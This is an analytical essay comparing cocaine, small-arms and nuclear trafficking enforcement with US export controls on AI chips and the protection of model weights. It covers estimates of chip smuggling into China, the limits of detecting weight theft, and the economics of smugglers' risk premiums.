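# What drug and arms trafficking enforcement reveals about controlling AI model weights and chips

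## AI chips, model weights and the rules that restrict them

AI chips are processors built for training and running large AI models, and model weights are the numbers that training produces. Governments, especially the United States, restrict who may buy the chips, and the companies that train the strongest models guard the weights against copying. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had got computers with Nvidia chips into China despite the restrictions, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026).

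Police, customs services and weapons inspectors have worked on similar problems for much longer. They have tried to keep cocaine off the street, guns away from criminals and insurgents, and nuclear material away from governments that want a bomb. Economists and criminologists have measured, with mixed success, what this enforcement achieves. Their findings are useful for thinking about chips, which are objects with serial numbers, and weights, which are files, but the differences between the goods limit how far the findings apply.

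### Chips, servers and weights

Training and running a model consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. People now count computing power in multiples of one H100's capacity, called H100-equivalents, and a newer chip may count as two or more.

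AI chips usually ship inside servers. The standard H100 server holds eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. It weighs about 130 kilograms, draws some ten kilowatts and sells for a few hundred thousand dollars. A data centre links hundreds or thousands of these servers. Its owner can train new models, run existing ones for paying users, or rent the servers out over the internet. A renter can do nearly everything the owner can without having the hardware, and American regulators did not deal with this until November 2026.

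A model starts as billions of random numbers, which training adjusts over weeks or months until the model predicts its training text well. The finished numbers are the weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Meta used about 16,000 H100 chips to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it published in 2024 for anyone to download. That version has 405 billion weights, so at two bytes per weight the file is about 810 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under two hours. One or two eight-chip servers can run the model.

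A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the 2,000 servers and months of work needed to train it. The developer loses both its commercial lead and control over how the model is used. While a model runs on its own machines, the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can't do any of this with a stolen copy, and the new holder can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

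Governments worry about how hostile actors could use strong AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American chip controls. Its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses that concern the agency.

Most of the regulation targets chips because they are easier to regulate than trained models. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computer scientist Samar Ansari makes the usual argument that computing power is detectable, since large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity; excludable, since a seller can refuse to supply it; and quantifiable, since one can count operations. Trained models meet these criteria much less well.

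### The rules on chips

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before a listed item may go to certain countries, buyers or uses. In October 2022 BIS applied one to AI chips bound for China. The rule covered fast chips that could also exchange data with each other above a set rate. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its top chips with slower connections between them. A year later BIS dropped the connection test. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) described the new rules, in effect from November 2023, as keeping the China-wide licence requirement while closing loopholes. The new rules also covered Chinese companies' operations in other countries, which BIS restated in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

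Nvidia then designed a still weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence for that chip too, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. By the summer the government had relented. It went further on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and its competitor AMD the MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20.

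BIS measures that power as total processing performance, or TPP: roughly, trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. An H100 or an H200 scores just under 16,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which put the President's announcement into law in January, set a ceiling of 21,000, along with a limit on memory speed. Above it, BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for China. Below it, officials now judge each application on its merits, subject to a long list of conditions:

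- The exporter has to show that American customers will not wait longer for their own orders.
- Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use at home.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before they leave.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The easier treatment does not extend beyond China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, still faces a presumption of refusal, so it is better placed to apply for chips at home than abroad.

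Legal sales have nonetheless stalled, partly because of decisions in Beijing. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in mid-November its interim chief executive said that it had stopped shipping them, without saying why. China had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so $2.4 billion buys perhaps 100,000 of them, and Nvidia must have booked most of that stockpile in another quarter or not booked it yet. If the reports are right, China's import restrictions limited sales of licensed H200s more than American export rules did in the autumn of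 2026.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully rent one in a third country. Now anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know that it will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that linked data centres count as one, and that an operator who takes on such customers later needs a licence at that point. Operators who already serve them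 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The recommendation systems of online shops and social networks are exempt.

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. Meta used roughly 31 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which would take 760 chips more than four and a half years. The threshold thus allows ordinary business use but leaves very little room for training a large model, at least within one data centre. A customer can still split the work among several unconnected providers, a weakness Ansari points out in customer checks generally.

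The same rule requires licences for five more countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, in which a legally sold good passes to a forbidden user. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where older rules use AI, because an executive order changed the term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, which is unusual for an export rule.

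Congress may tighten the rules further. The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would both tighten controls on chip exports, have bipartisan support. In January 2026 the House passed a third bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, that bill would write BIS's power over remote access into statute, and the agency's budget rose 23% for the 2026 fiscal year.

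The money matters because a licence requirement does not by itself identify violators. Ansari observed in April 2026 that chip controls depend on the ability to check who is using a chip after its sale and to notice when it has gone through a third country, but do not provide either ability. The November rule closes the rental gap on paper, but it still depends on what an exporter knows about a customer and how thoroughly the exporter has checked.

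### The rules on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written one control on model weights and never enforced it. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). BIS's official summary also announced a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning those whose weights have not been published. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, about two and a half times what Meta had used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. BIS excluded published weights because anyone could already download them.

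Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS said the rule could hinder American innovation and complicate relations with partner countries. These seem to be objections to the chip tiers rather than to controlling weights in particular. The guidance BIS issued the same day dealt with chips, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The November 2026 rule then removed the weights category, 4E091, from the control list.

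Older, more general laws still apply. Prosecutors can charge someone who steals weights under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers trade secrets, or under computer intrusion statutes. Export law also bars supplies to weapons programmes and blacklisted buyers, even if the item has no category of its own. But BIS has long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server, without being able to download it, receives no export. By that reasoning, a customer abroad who types questions into an American chatbot does not receive an export, while one who obtains the weights does.

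Some newer laws put duties on developers. A California law passed in September 2025 makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The EU's AI Act has required adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. This approach suits weights better than licensing does. Licensing restricts companies that want to send their weights somewhere, but few companies with a secret model want to do that, and thieves would ignore the requirement.

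### The stages of an illicit trade

Goods in any illicit trade go through five stages, though some move through a few of them quickly. Someone produces the good, and someone who should not have it acquires it by purchase, fraud, bribery or theft. It is then transported to the buyer, resold, often several times, and finally used. The stage at which the first crime happens varies considerably between trades.

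Farmers in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia grow practically all of the world's coca, and the cocaine that laboratories make from it is contraband almost everywhere from the moment it is produced. Users consume the drug and buy more, so suppliers have to keep producing and moving it.

Most small arms, meaning pistols, rifles and light weapons that one person or a small crew can carry, begin as legal goods. More than a thousand companies in about a hundred countries make them for armies, police forces and shops. The first crime tends to happen when a dealer sells to a front buyer or a soldier sells from the armoury. Rifles work for decades, so weapons diverted once can be used in several wars.

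The nuclear trade is tiny by comparison. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only a dozen or so states can make. The typical customer is a government, and it usually wants to buy the means of making the material. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, whose network supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea, sold centrifuge parts and designs. The designs are the closest thing in the three older trades to stolen weights, because the seller can keep a copy and sell it again.

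AI chips resemble guns at the start of the supply chain. They are made and sold legally, and then, in several recent American prosecutions, a front company lies about their destination. At the end of the chain they are more like nuclear goods. The buyer who matters most is an organisation that needs thousands of chips working together, plus the electricity and engineers to run them, which makes their use hard to hide.

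Stolen weights have almost no transit stage, and they don't need to be resold, since the thief may also be the user. Running them takes chips, so chip controls also limit what someone can do with a stolen model, though much less than they limit training. A private copy may run on one or two servers, and only a service for millions of people needs a large data centre.

The nuclear row below covers the material alone, leaving out designs and equipment.

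| Good | Producers | Consumed or durable | Serial number | Copyable | Typical buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | Very many farms and laboratories, in three countries | Consumed | No | No | Individual users |
| Firearms | Over a thousand companies | Durable, for decades | Yes, unless someone files it off | No, though workshops can imitate them | Individuals, gangs, armed groups |
| Nuclear material | A dozen or so states | Durable | On containers only; inspectors weigh and analyse the contents | No | Governments that want a bomb |
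| AI chips | A few designers, most of whom use one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC | Durable, but outdated within years | Yes | No | Companies and state laboratories |
| Model weights | A few developers for the strongest models | Durable, but outdated within months or years | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No open market known; most likely a state or a rival developer |

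## Leakage: how much gets through, and how anyone can know

Leakage is the quantity of a controlled good that reaches forbidden users despite the control. Because smugglers hide their trade, researchers estimate leakage from the part that is discovered, and they have to judge how large that part is. The interdiction rate is the share of an illicit flow that authorities seize on its way to the buyer. It is easily confused with the detection rate, which is the share that authorities or reporters ever learn about, including goods discovered long after they arrived.

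Suppose a ring sends ten truckloads of servers across a border and customs officers seize the last one. Through the driver's phone, they find records of four earlier loads. The interdiction rate is 10%, the detection rate is 50%, and the leakage is nine truckloads, because the four loads discovered later still got through. An analyst who knew about the five loads and the detection rate would divide five by 0.5 and get the right total, ten. Dividing by the interdiction rate instead would wrongly give fifty.

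### Cocaine

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates world cocaine production from the area under coca and its yield, and adds up the seizures governments report. For 2024, it estimated production at about 4,100 tonnes of potential pure cocaine, with a range of 3,800 to 4,700 (Palacios, 2026, *Ecuador ports and bananas fuel record global cocaine trade, UN finds*). Colombia seized about 966 tonnes, roughly 40% of world seizures, which implies that about 2,400 tonnes were seized worldwide, or 59% of estimated production. The share was similar in 2023, at 61%, based on UNODC figures in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn of 3,708 tonnes produced and 2,275 seized.

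*The Coast Guard has seized a record amount of cocaine* (Goodman and Mustian, 2025) reports that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November 2025 that drug organisations had already "baked in" the loss of perhaps 5% of their shipments. It also reports that the Coast Guard stops less than 10% of the cocaine that officials believe heads for the United States on small vessels.

Differences in purity explain part of the gap. UNODC reports manufacture as pure cocaine, while police weigh what they seize, including any cutting agents. If seizures averaged 70% purity, 2,400 tonnes would contain about 1,700 tonnes of pure cocaine, and the ratio of seizures to manufacture would fall from 59% to 41%.

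Where cocaine is seized explains more of the difference. South American authorities made 64% of the world's seizures by weight in 2024, up from 40% in 1998, according to UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures*. Much of that cocaine had not yet left for a foreign market, so a trafficker who counts losses at sea would not include it. Subtracting South American seizures from production, still assuming 70% purity, leaves about 3,000 tonnes to go abroad. Authorities elsewhere seized about 600 tonnes of that, or 20%.

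Double counting may lower this further. UNODC relies on national reports, and when two countries stop a boat together, both may report the whole load. Nobody seems to know how often this happens. The 5% and 20% figures could also both be right, because a load that faces a 5% risk of seizure on each of four legs has about a 19% chance of being seized along the way.

As a rate for the whole trade, though, 5% is hard to believe. Dawn reported 25 million cocaine users in 2023. If traffickers had lost only 5% of that year's output, there would have been about 140 grams of pure cocaine for each user, or nearly 0.4 grams a day, and many users take it only a few times a year. The Coast Guard's percentage is hard to believe for a similar reason. The Coast Guard seized a record 225 tonnes in a year. If that were under 10% of the flow on small vessels, more than 2,250 tonnes would have set out for the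 United States by that route alone, over half of UNODC's estimate of world production. Either the estimates of the flow are too high, UNODC's production estimate is too low, or the percentage comes from years when the Coast Guard seized less.

The amount manufactured is also an estimate. UNODC attributed the 34% jump in 2023 partly to new data on yields, so some of the increase may have happened unnoticed in earlier years. A revision like that changes the share that police appear to seize, even if the amount they seize stays the same.

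Between 2005 and 2024, UNODC's figures for manufacture and seizures had a correlation of 0.95. That is what one would expect if police caught a constant share, but it does not prove that they do, because two series that both climb steeply will usually correlate. Manufacture rose more than fourfold between 2014 and 2024, and seizures broadly kept pace. If the share caught was constant, the quantity that got past the police also rose more than fourfold, so record seizures do not show that less is getting through.

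A fall in seizures is just as ambiguous. According to UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), cocaine seizures in Western and Central Europe rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2023, and then traffickers moved away from large shipments. European seizures fell in 2024 while world output reached a record high.

### Epoch AI's estimate for chips

Chip smuggling has no equivalent of the coca survey, and customs officers have announced only a handful of seizures, so researchers start from detection. The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It covers chips physically moved into China up to the end of 2025, but not chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

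Epoch estimated the same quantity twice, once from the chips leaving legal supply and once from the chips on sale in China. For the first estimate, it built a database of diversion allegations from indictments and investigative journalism. The alleged cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, because newer chips count as more than one H100 each. The smallest case involves a student with six chips, while two cases account for 89% of the total. One of the two involves employees of the server maker Super Micro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find at its sites.

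The database leaves out smuggling attempts that Epoch knew had failed. Its detection rate is therefore the share of successful smuggling that has become public, which can't be compared directly with the share of cocaine that police seize. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch chose a median of about 25%, influenced by estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud.

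Epoch gives the range around that median inconsistently: 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a footnote. The footnote is probably the one that Epoch used. In a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve that Epoch uses for some other inputs, the median is the square root of the product of the two ends. For 10 and 60 this is 24.5, exactly the median in the footnote, while for 10 and 80 it is 28. The difference matters mainly at the low end of the estimate. Before any discounts, 282,000 H100-equivalents of known cases imply these totals:

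| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 350,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 |
| 25% | about 1.1 million |
| 10% | 2.8 million |

Epoch then discounted the allegations, since courts have not tested most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. It assumed that between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case arrived, and that between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips in the Megaspeed case did. It also assumed that the reporting in general was about 80% accurate. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 153,000 H100-equivalents, and dividing by 24.5% gives roughly 620,000. Epoch's simulation, which draws each input at random many thousands of times, gave a somewhat lower estimate, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

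The second estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, with each vendor handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when Washington blocked the H20, because one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips then. For 2024, the middle of these ranges is about 75 vendors with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch also assumed that end users arrange their own imports of about 18% of smuggled chips, bypassing the dealers, which brings the figure to nearly 145,000. Over both years, the method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

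Vendors have reasons to exaggerate to journalists, and a chip that passes through two brokers may be counted in the sales of both, just as one boat may be counted twice when two navies report it.

Epoch then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the diversion side, and arrived at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is above 615,000, the midpoint of the two separate estimates (530,000 and 700,000), even though the weighting favours the lower one. Both distributions have long upper tails, so averaging draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two methods go wrong for different reasons. They share some of the same news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's interval. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power at the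 median and most of it at the upper end.

### Other estimates and the trade records

Epoch borrowed much of the vendor model from Grunewald and Fist (2025), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their median estimate was that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, though they thought anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand possible. That median was about eleven times the 12,500 chips that, in October 2023, they had given even odds of a concerted smuggling effort exceeding in 2024. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, with a total stock of perhaps 100,000 H100s. Some of these listings were surely fake, and the largest deals would not appear there.

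*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, takes the 140,000 chips for 2024, treats each as one H100, and adds 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 from its own simulation. The simulation's median for 2025 was 240,000 before news of the Super Micro case broke, so a single prosecution raised it by 30%.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 17,000 to 780,000 |
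| ChinaTalk | mostly 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree reasonably well, but their agreement is weaker support than it looks. ChinaTalk adopted the 2024 figure unchanged, Epoch reused the assumptions behind it, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. Most of the remaining difference between Epoch and ChinaTalk comes from the mix of chips. Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and ChinaTalk counts a Blackwell B200 as about two and a half H100s.

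Customs records offer a check that doesn't rely on smugglers talking to reporters. One country should record a legal shipment as an export and the other should record it as an import. Juniewicz compared these records for servers in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The comparison can reveal smuggling because the importer can declare the chips, which are legal to sell inside China, while the exporter in Malaysia has to hide them. Grunewald and Fist report that smugglers have labelled shipments as tea or toys.

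The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Super Micro case. That is consistent with Epoch's total, since Malaysia is only one route. But some of the gap may be innocent, because customs services often record the country where a product was made rather than the country it arrived from, and "servers" includes ordinary machines without AI chips. The comparison also misses any shipment that both the exporter and the importer disguised.

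Seizures are tiny next to this trade gap. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million (about US$13 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they intercepted a shipment worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together, the two seizures equal less than 2% of the gap for an average year in 2024–25. The periods don't match and some seizures may not have been announced, so this is a rough guide at best, but it suggests an interdiction rate in the low single digits on this route.

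Other public records reveal even less. The Washington nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement notices and Asian trade data and found 56 restricted chips bought by universities and 50 diverted shipments, worth about $15 million in all. At Super Micro prices, Epoch's 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost nearly $12 billion. If Epoch is right, C4ADS found about a thousandth of the trade. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the total.

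Researchers can also look for chips where people use them. Ukrainian soldiers collected Russian weapons, which let outside investigators trace the Western chips inside, but Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody can do this in China. Researchers can study Chinese AI models instead, and they found traces of Blackwell chips in six of them, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The traces are good evidence that the developers used these chips. They are poor evidence of smuggling, because the developers may have rented the chips in overseas data centres, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026.

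### Does one arrest expose the earlier shipments?

Epoch defends a detection rate higher than those for some other illicit trades by arguing that detection is easier than interception, because catching a repeat offender reveals their previous transactions. The effect depends on how many shipments each smuggler makes. If smugglers each planned 20 shipments, faced a 5% chance of capture each time, and stopped when caught, police would seize 5% of all shipments. If each arrest also exposed the smuggler's whole history, police would eventually learn about 44% of shipments. If every smuggler made only one shipment, the detection rate would also be 5%.

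The argument applies better to chips than to cocaine. Captured boat crews give the Coast Guard useful information about routes, as Goodman and Mustian reported, but they are poor labourers hired for one trip and know little about past loads. A server company has invoices, serial numbers, bank transfers and emails. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors could put sales to one front company at $2.5 billion, although they specified only $510 million of servers that had reached China, all within two months of 2025.

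Whether the trade is concentrated enough is harder to establish. Two operations dominate Epoch's database, but large operations are also the most likely to attract investigation, so the database would look like this even if small dealers carried most of the chips. The reports of many Chinese vendors with dozens of chips each suggest that small dealers matter. Smugglers can also hide the connection between shipments by using new shell companies. Grunewald and Fist note that setting up a shell company takes a few thousand dollars and hours or days, while uncovering its purpose can take years.

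The comparison with tax evasion is also weak because tax agencies can closely audit a random sample of taxpayers to see what their ordinary work misses, and nobody has done this for chip buyers. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote, and Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing reportedly keep it from investigating inside China. A detection rate of 25% seems plausible for large diversions by companies with American records, but optimistic for the small dealers. If the true rate for the whole trade were half that, the diversion estimate would double.

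Learning about old shipments also does little to reduce leakage directly. It may lead to convictions and deter other smugglers, but BIS cannot recover chips that are already in a Chinese data centre.

### Model weights

None of these methods works for weights. UNODC starts from fields that a satellite can photograph, and Nvidia could compare the chips Megaspeed had imported with the ones on its racks. Copying a model leaves the developer's own files in place, so there is no shortfall to measure. There is also no second customs record to compare and no known market whose vendors a reporter could count. The detected cases come mostly from people who wanted attention or had no reason to hide, such as whoever posted Meta's first Llama model for download in March 2023. A government that stole weights for its own use would keep the theft secret.

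The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of how many there have been. If thieves had secretly copied five models, and each theft had a one in four chance of becoming public, there would be a 24% chance that none was publicly known. At a one in ten chance, it would be 59%. These detection rates are guesses, based on even less evidence than Epoch's.

If customs officers stop half of the smuggled chips, the buyers get half as much computing power, but a thief who gets one complete copy of the weights has the whole model. For weights, it is therefore more useful to estimate the chance that at least one copy escapes while the model is still valuable than the percentage of copies stopped. Developers hold most of the evidence for that estimate in their logs of who opened the files and how much data left the network. They have little reason to publish this evidence, and an intruder skilled enough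 to take the weights may be able to alter the logs.

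## Risk premium: how enforcement changes the price of smuggled goods

Customs officers can reduce leakage without seizing much if the risk of seizure and prison raises prices enough to deter some buyers. The risk premium is the part of a smuggled good's price that pays traffickers for taking those risks. "Risks and Prices", a 1986 article by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, developed the idea, and most research on drug enforcement and prices has built on it.

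### The risks-and-prices model

Reuter and Kleiman assumed that drug dealers sell drugs to make money. A dealer who expects to lose some shipments, and who may go to prison or get shot, will keep selling only if the price makes up for these risks, much as miners expect more pay than builders. Competition stops dealers from charging much more than that price. In the long run, enforcement therefore acts like a tax that dealers pass on to users.

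For a single smuggling trip, the lowest price that keeps a smuggler in business is:

delivered price = (purchase price + transport + pay for risk) / (1 − share seized)

Smugglers have to recover the cost of seized shipments from the ones that arrive, so they divide their cost per kilogram shipped by the share that arrives. If police always seize a third of shipments, traffickers send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram they deliver (Caulkins and Reuter 2010, *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*).

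The effect of seizures on price depends on the good. Suppose a cocaine smuggler's costs, including pay for risk, are $10,000 a kilogram. If police seize 10% of loads, the delivered price is about $11,100, and if they seize 20%, it is $12,500. Doubling the seizure rate adds about $1.40 a gram, which is little against a retail price near $100 a gram. Now suppose a chip smuggler's costs are $54,000 a chip. The same doubling raises the price from $60,000 to $67,500.

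Both delivered prices rise by 12.5%. But cocaine then passes through several more dealers, who each charge for their own risks. The delivered price is only about a tenth of what the user pays, so the user's price rises by a much smaller percentage. A smuggled chip is resold only once or twice before it reaches its user, whose price rises by nearly the full 12.5%.

Chip smugglers also have far more money tied up in their goods. Around 1990, a kilogram of cocaine cost less than $1,500 at export, so a trafficker could replace a lost load cheaply. A chip smuggler has to buy the chips at the legal price. In two smuggling cases for which Epoch AI gives both prices, the legal price was about half the resale price in one and nearly four-fifths in the other.

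The $1.40 estimate assumes that dealers further down the chain add only the extra dollar cost to their prices. Some of their costs, such as theft by employees, grow with the value of the drug, so they may instead raise prices by the same percentage as their suppliers. In that case the gram would cost $12.50 more. Caulkins and Reuter leave the question open. They report that wholesale and retail cocaine prices moved in proportion in the 1980s and early 1990s, but both were falling, perhaps for the same reasons. The question matters less for chips, which are resold only a few times.

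Caulkins and Reuter also reprint their own estimate of what made up the retail price of cocaine in 1990:

| Component | Share of retail price |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Seizure of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and stock | about 2% |
| Pay for the risk of prison | 24% |
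| Pay for physical risk | 33% |

Most of the cost of importing cocaine is also payment for risk. A courier company would have carried a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for under $50, while smugglers charged about $13,500 for a kilogram of cocaine. Including importing, around 70% of cocaine's price compensated people for risk. The largest part was for the risk of violence from other criminals, and that estimate comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when drug violence was near its peak. Nobody has reported chip smugglers shooting at each other, so the chip trade probably lacks the largest part of cocaine's risk premium.

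### What happened to drug prices

Between 1985 and 2005, the price of cocaine in the United States fell to a quarter of its 1985 level, although the risk premium model alone would predict a large increase from the crackdown on the drug. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of incarceration was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985. Their prices are adjusted for inflation and purity, so a $100 gram that is half cocaine counts as $200 per pure gram. Growing demand can't explain the fall, since it would have pushed prices up, and the number of chronic users fell by a third between 1988 and 2000.

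Several things may have outweighed the extra prison risk. Drug violence probably declined as dealers and users aged, so sellers needed less pay for physical danger. Larger markets may have made distribution cheaper. Dealers may also adjust slowly to higher risk, because an illegal business almost never loses money, so one that charges too little for the risk of prison doesn't go bankrupt. The owner learns of the mistake only when arrested, and by then someone else, perhaps just out of prison and unable to find other work, is ready to take over.

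Enforcement in producing countries has even less effect on retail prices. Drug prices there are only 1–2% of retail prices in rich countries, so even a fivefold increase in the price of cocaine in Colombia might add only 4–8% to its street price in the United States. Controls on the chemicals that laboratories need are limited for the same reason, unless producers can't replace a chemical at any price.

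Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, reviewed the studies that had tested this question directly. They concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further. The studies were few, measured different things and had serious methodological problems.

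The economist Daniel Mejía took up one of those problems in a published reply, *Yet Another Dimension of the Ineffectiveness of Supply-Side Interventions* (2014). He largely agreed with the conclusion, but pointed out that hardly any study had a change in enforcement that was independent of the drug market. If cheap cocaine floods a city and the police respond with more arrests, the data will show many arrests alongside low prices, even if the arrests kept prices from falling further. Mejía also noticed a conflict with other research, which finds that crackdowns increase violence. The usual explanation is that scarcity raises prices and gives gangs more money to fight over, but that can't be right if crackdowns don't raise prices. Either the violence has another cause or the price studies have missed an increase.

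The evidence that extra enforcement spending achieves little is stronger at high levels of spending than at low ones. Caulkins and Reuter estimated that the United States spent about $40 billion a year on drug control in the late 2000s, three-quarters of it on enforcement, and Pollack and Reuter doubted the value of more enforcement only in countries that already enforce heavily. Spending on chip enforcement is tiny by comparison, so its returns may not have leveled off yet.

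### Small markets and mass markets

Caulkins and Reuter argue that enforcement is better at preventing a mass market than at shrinking one. When a drug has few users, buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, and a modest police effort puts every seller at considerable risk. Once the drug is common, the same effort is spread over many more people. Kleiman called this enforcement swamping. If a market grows tenfold and the police effort grows fivefold, the risk per kilogram halves.

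A market can therefore settle at a low level or a high one, with a tipping point in between. In most of the mathematical models, the tipping point is near the low end, perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the market's eventual size, so a market may pass it before anyone considers the market a problem. Caulkins and Reuter could find very few countries that had pushed a mass market back down. Their clearest example is Communist China's suppression of opium in the 1950s, and they knew of no similar success by a democracy. Successful prevention is harder to document, because a market that never formed leaves no data. Drugs such as PCP and GHB may have stayed rare because of policing, or because few people wanted them.

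The theory fits chips in some ways. Epoch AI's central estimates are that 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. If the American enforcement effort stayed about the same, the effort per smuggled H100-equivalent fell by two-thirds. By this reasoning, enforcement would have taken the least effort in 2023, when smuggling was still small. Each new generation of chips starts with few units in circulation, which might give BIS another chance, but the dealers and routes from the previous generation are already in place.

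### How buyers respond to price

A higher price reduces leakage only if buyers respond by buying less. Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic if the quantity changes by less than 1%. If enforcement raises the price by 10% and the elasticity is −0.5, buyers purchase 5% less, but smugglers' total revenue rises by 4.5%. If the elasticity is −2, buyers purchase 20% less and revenue falls by 12%.

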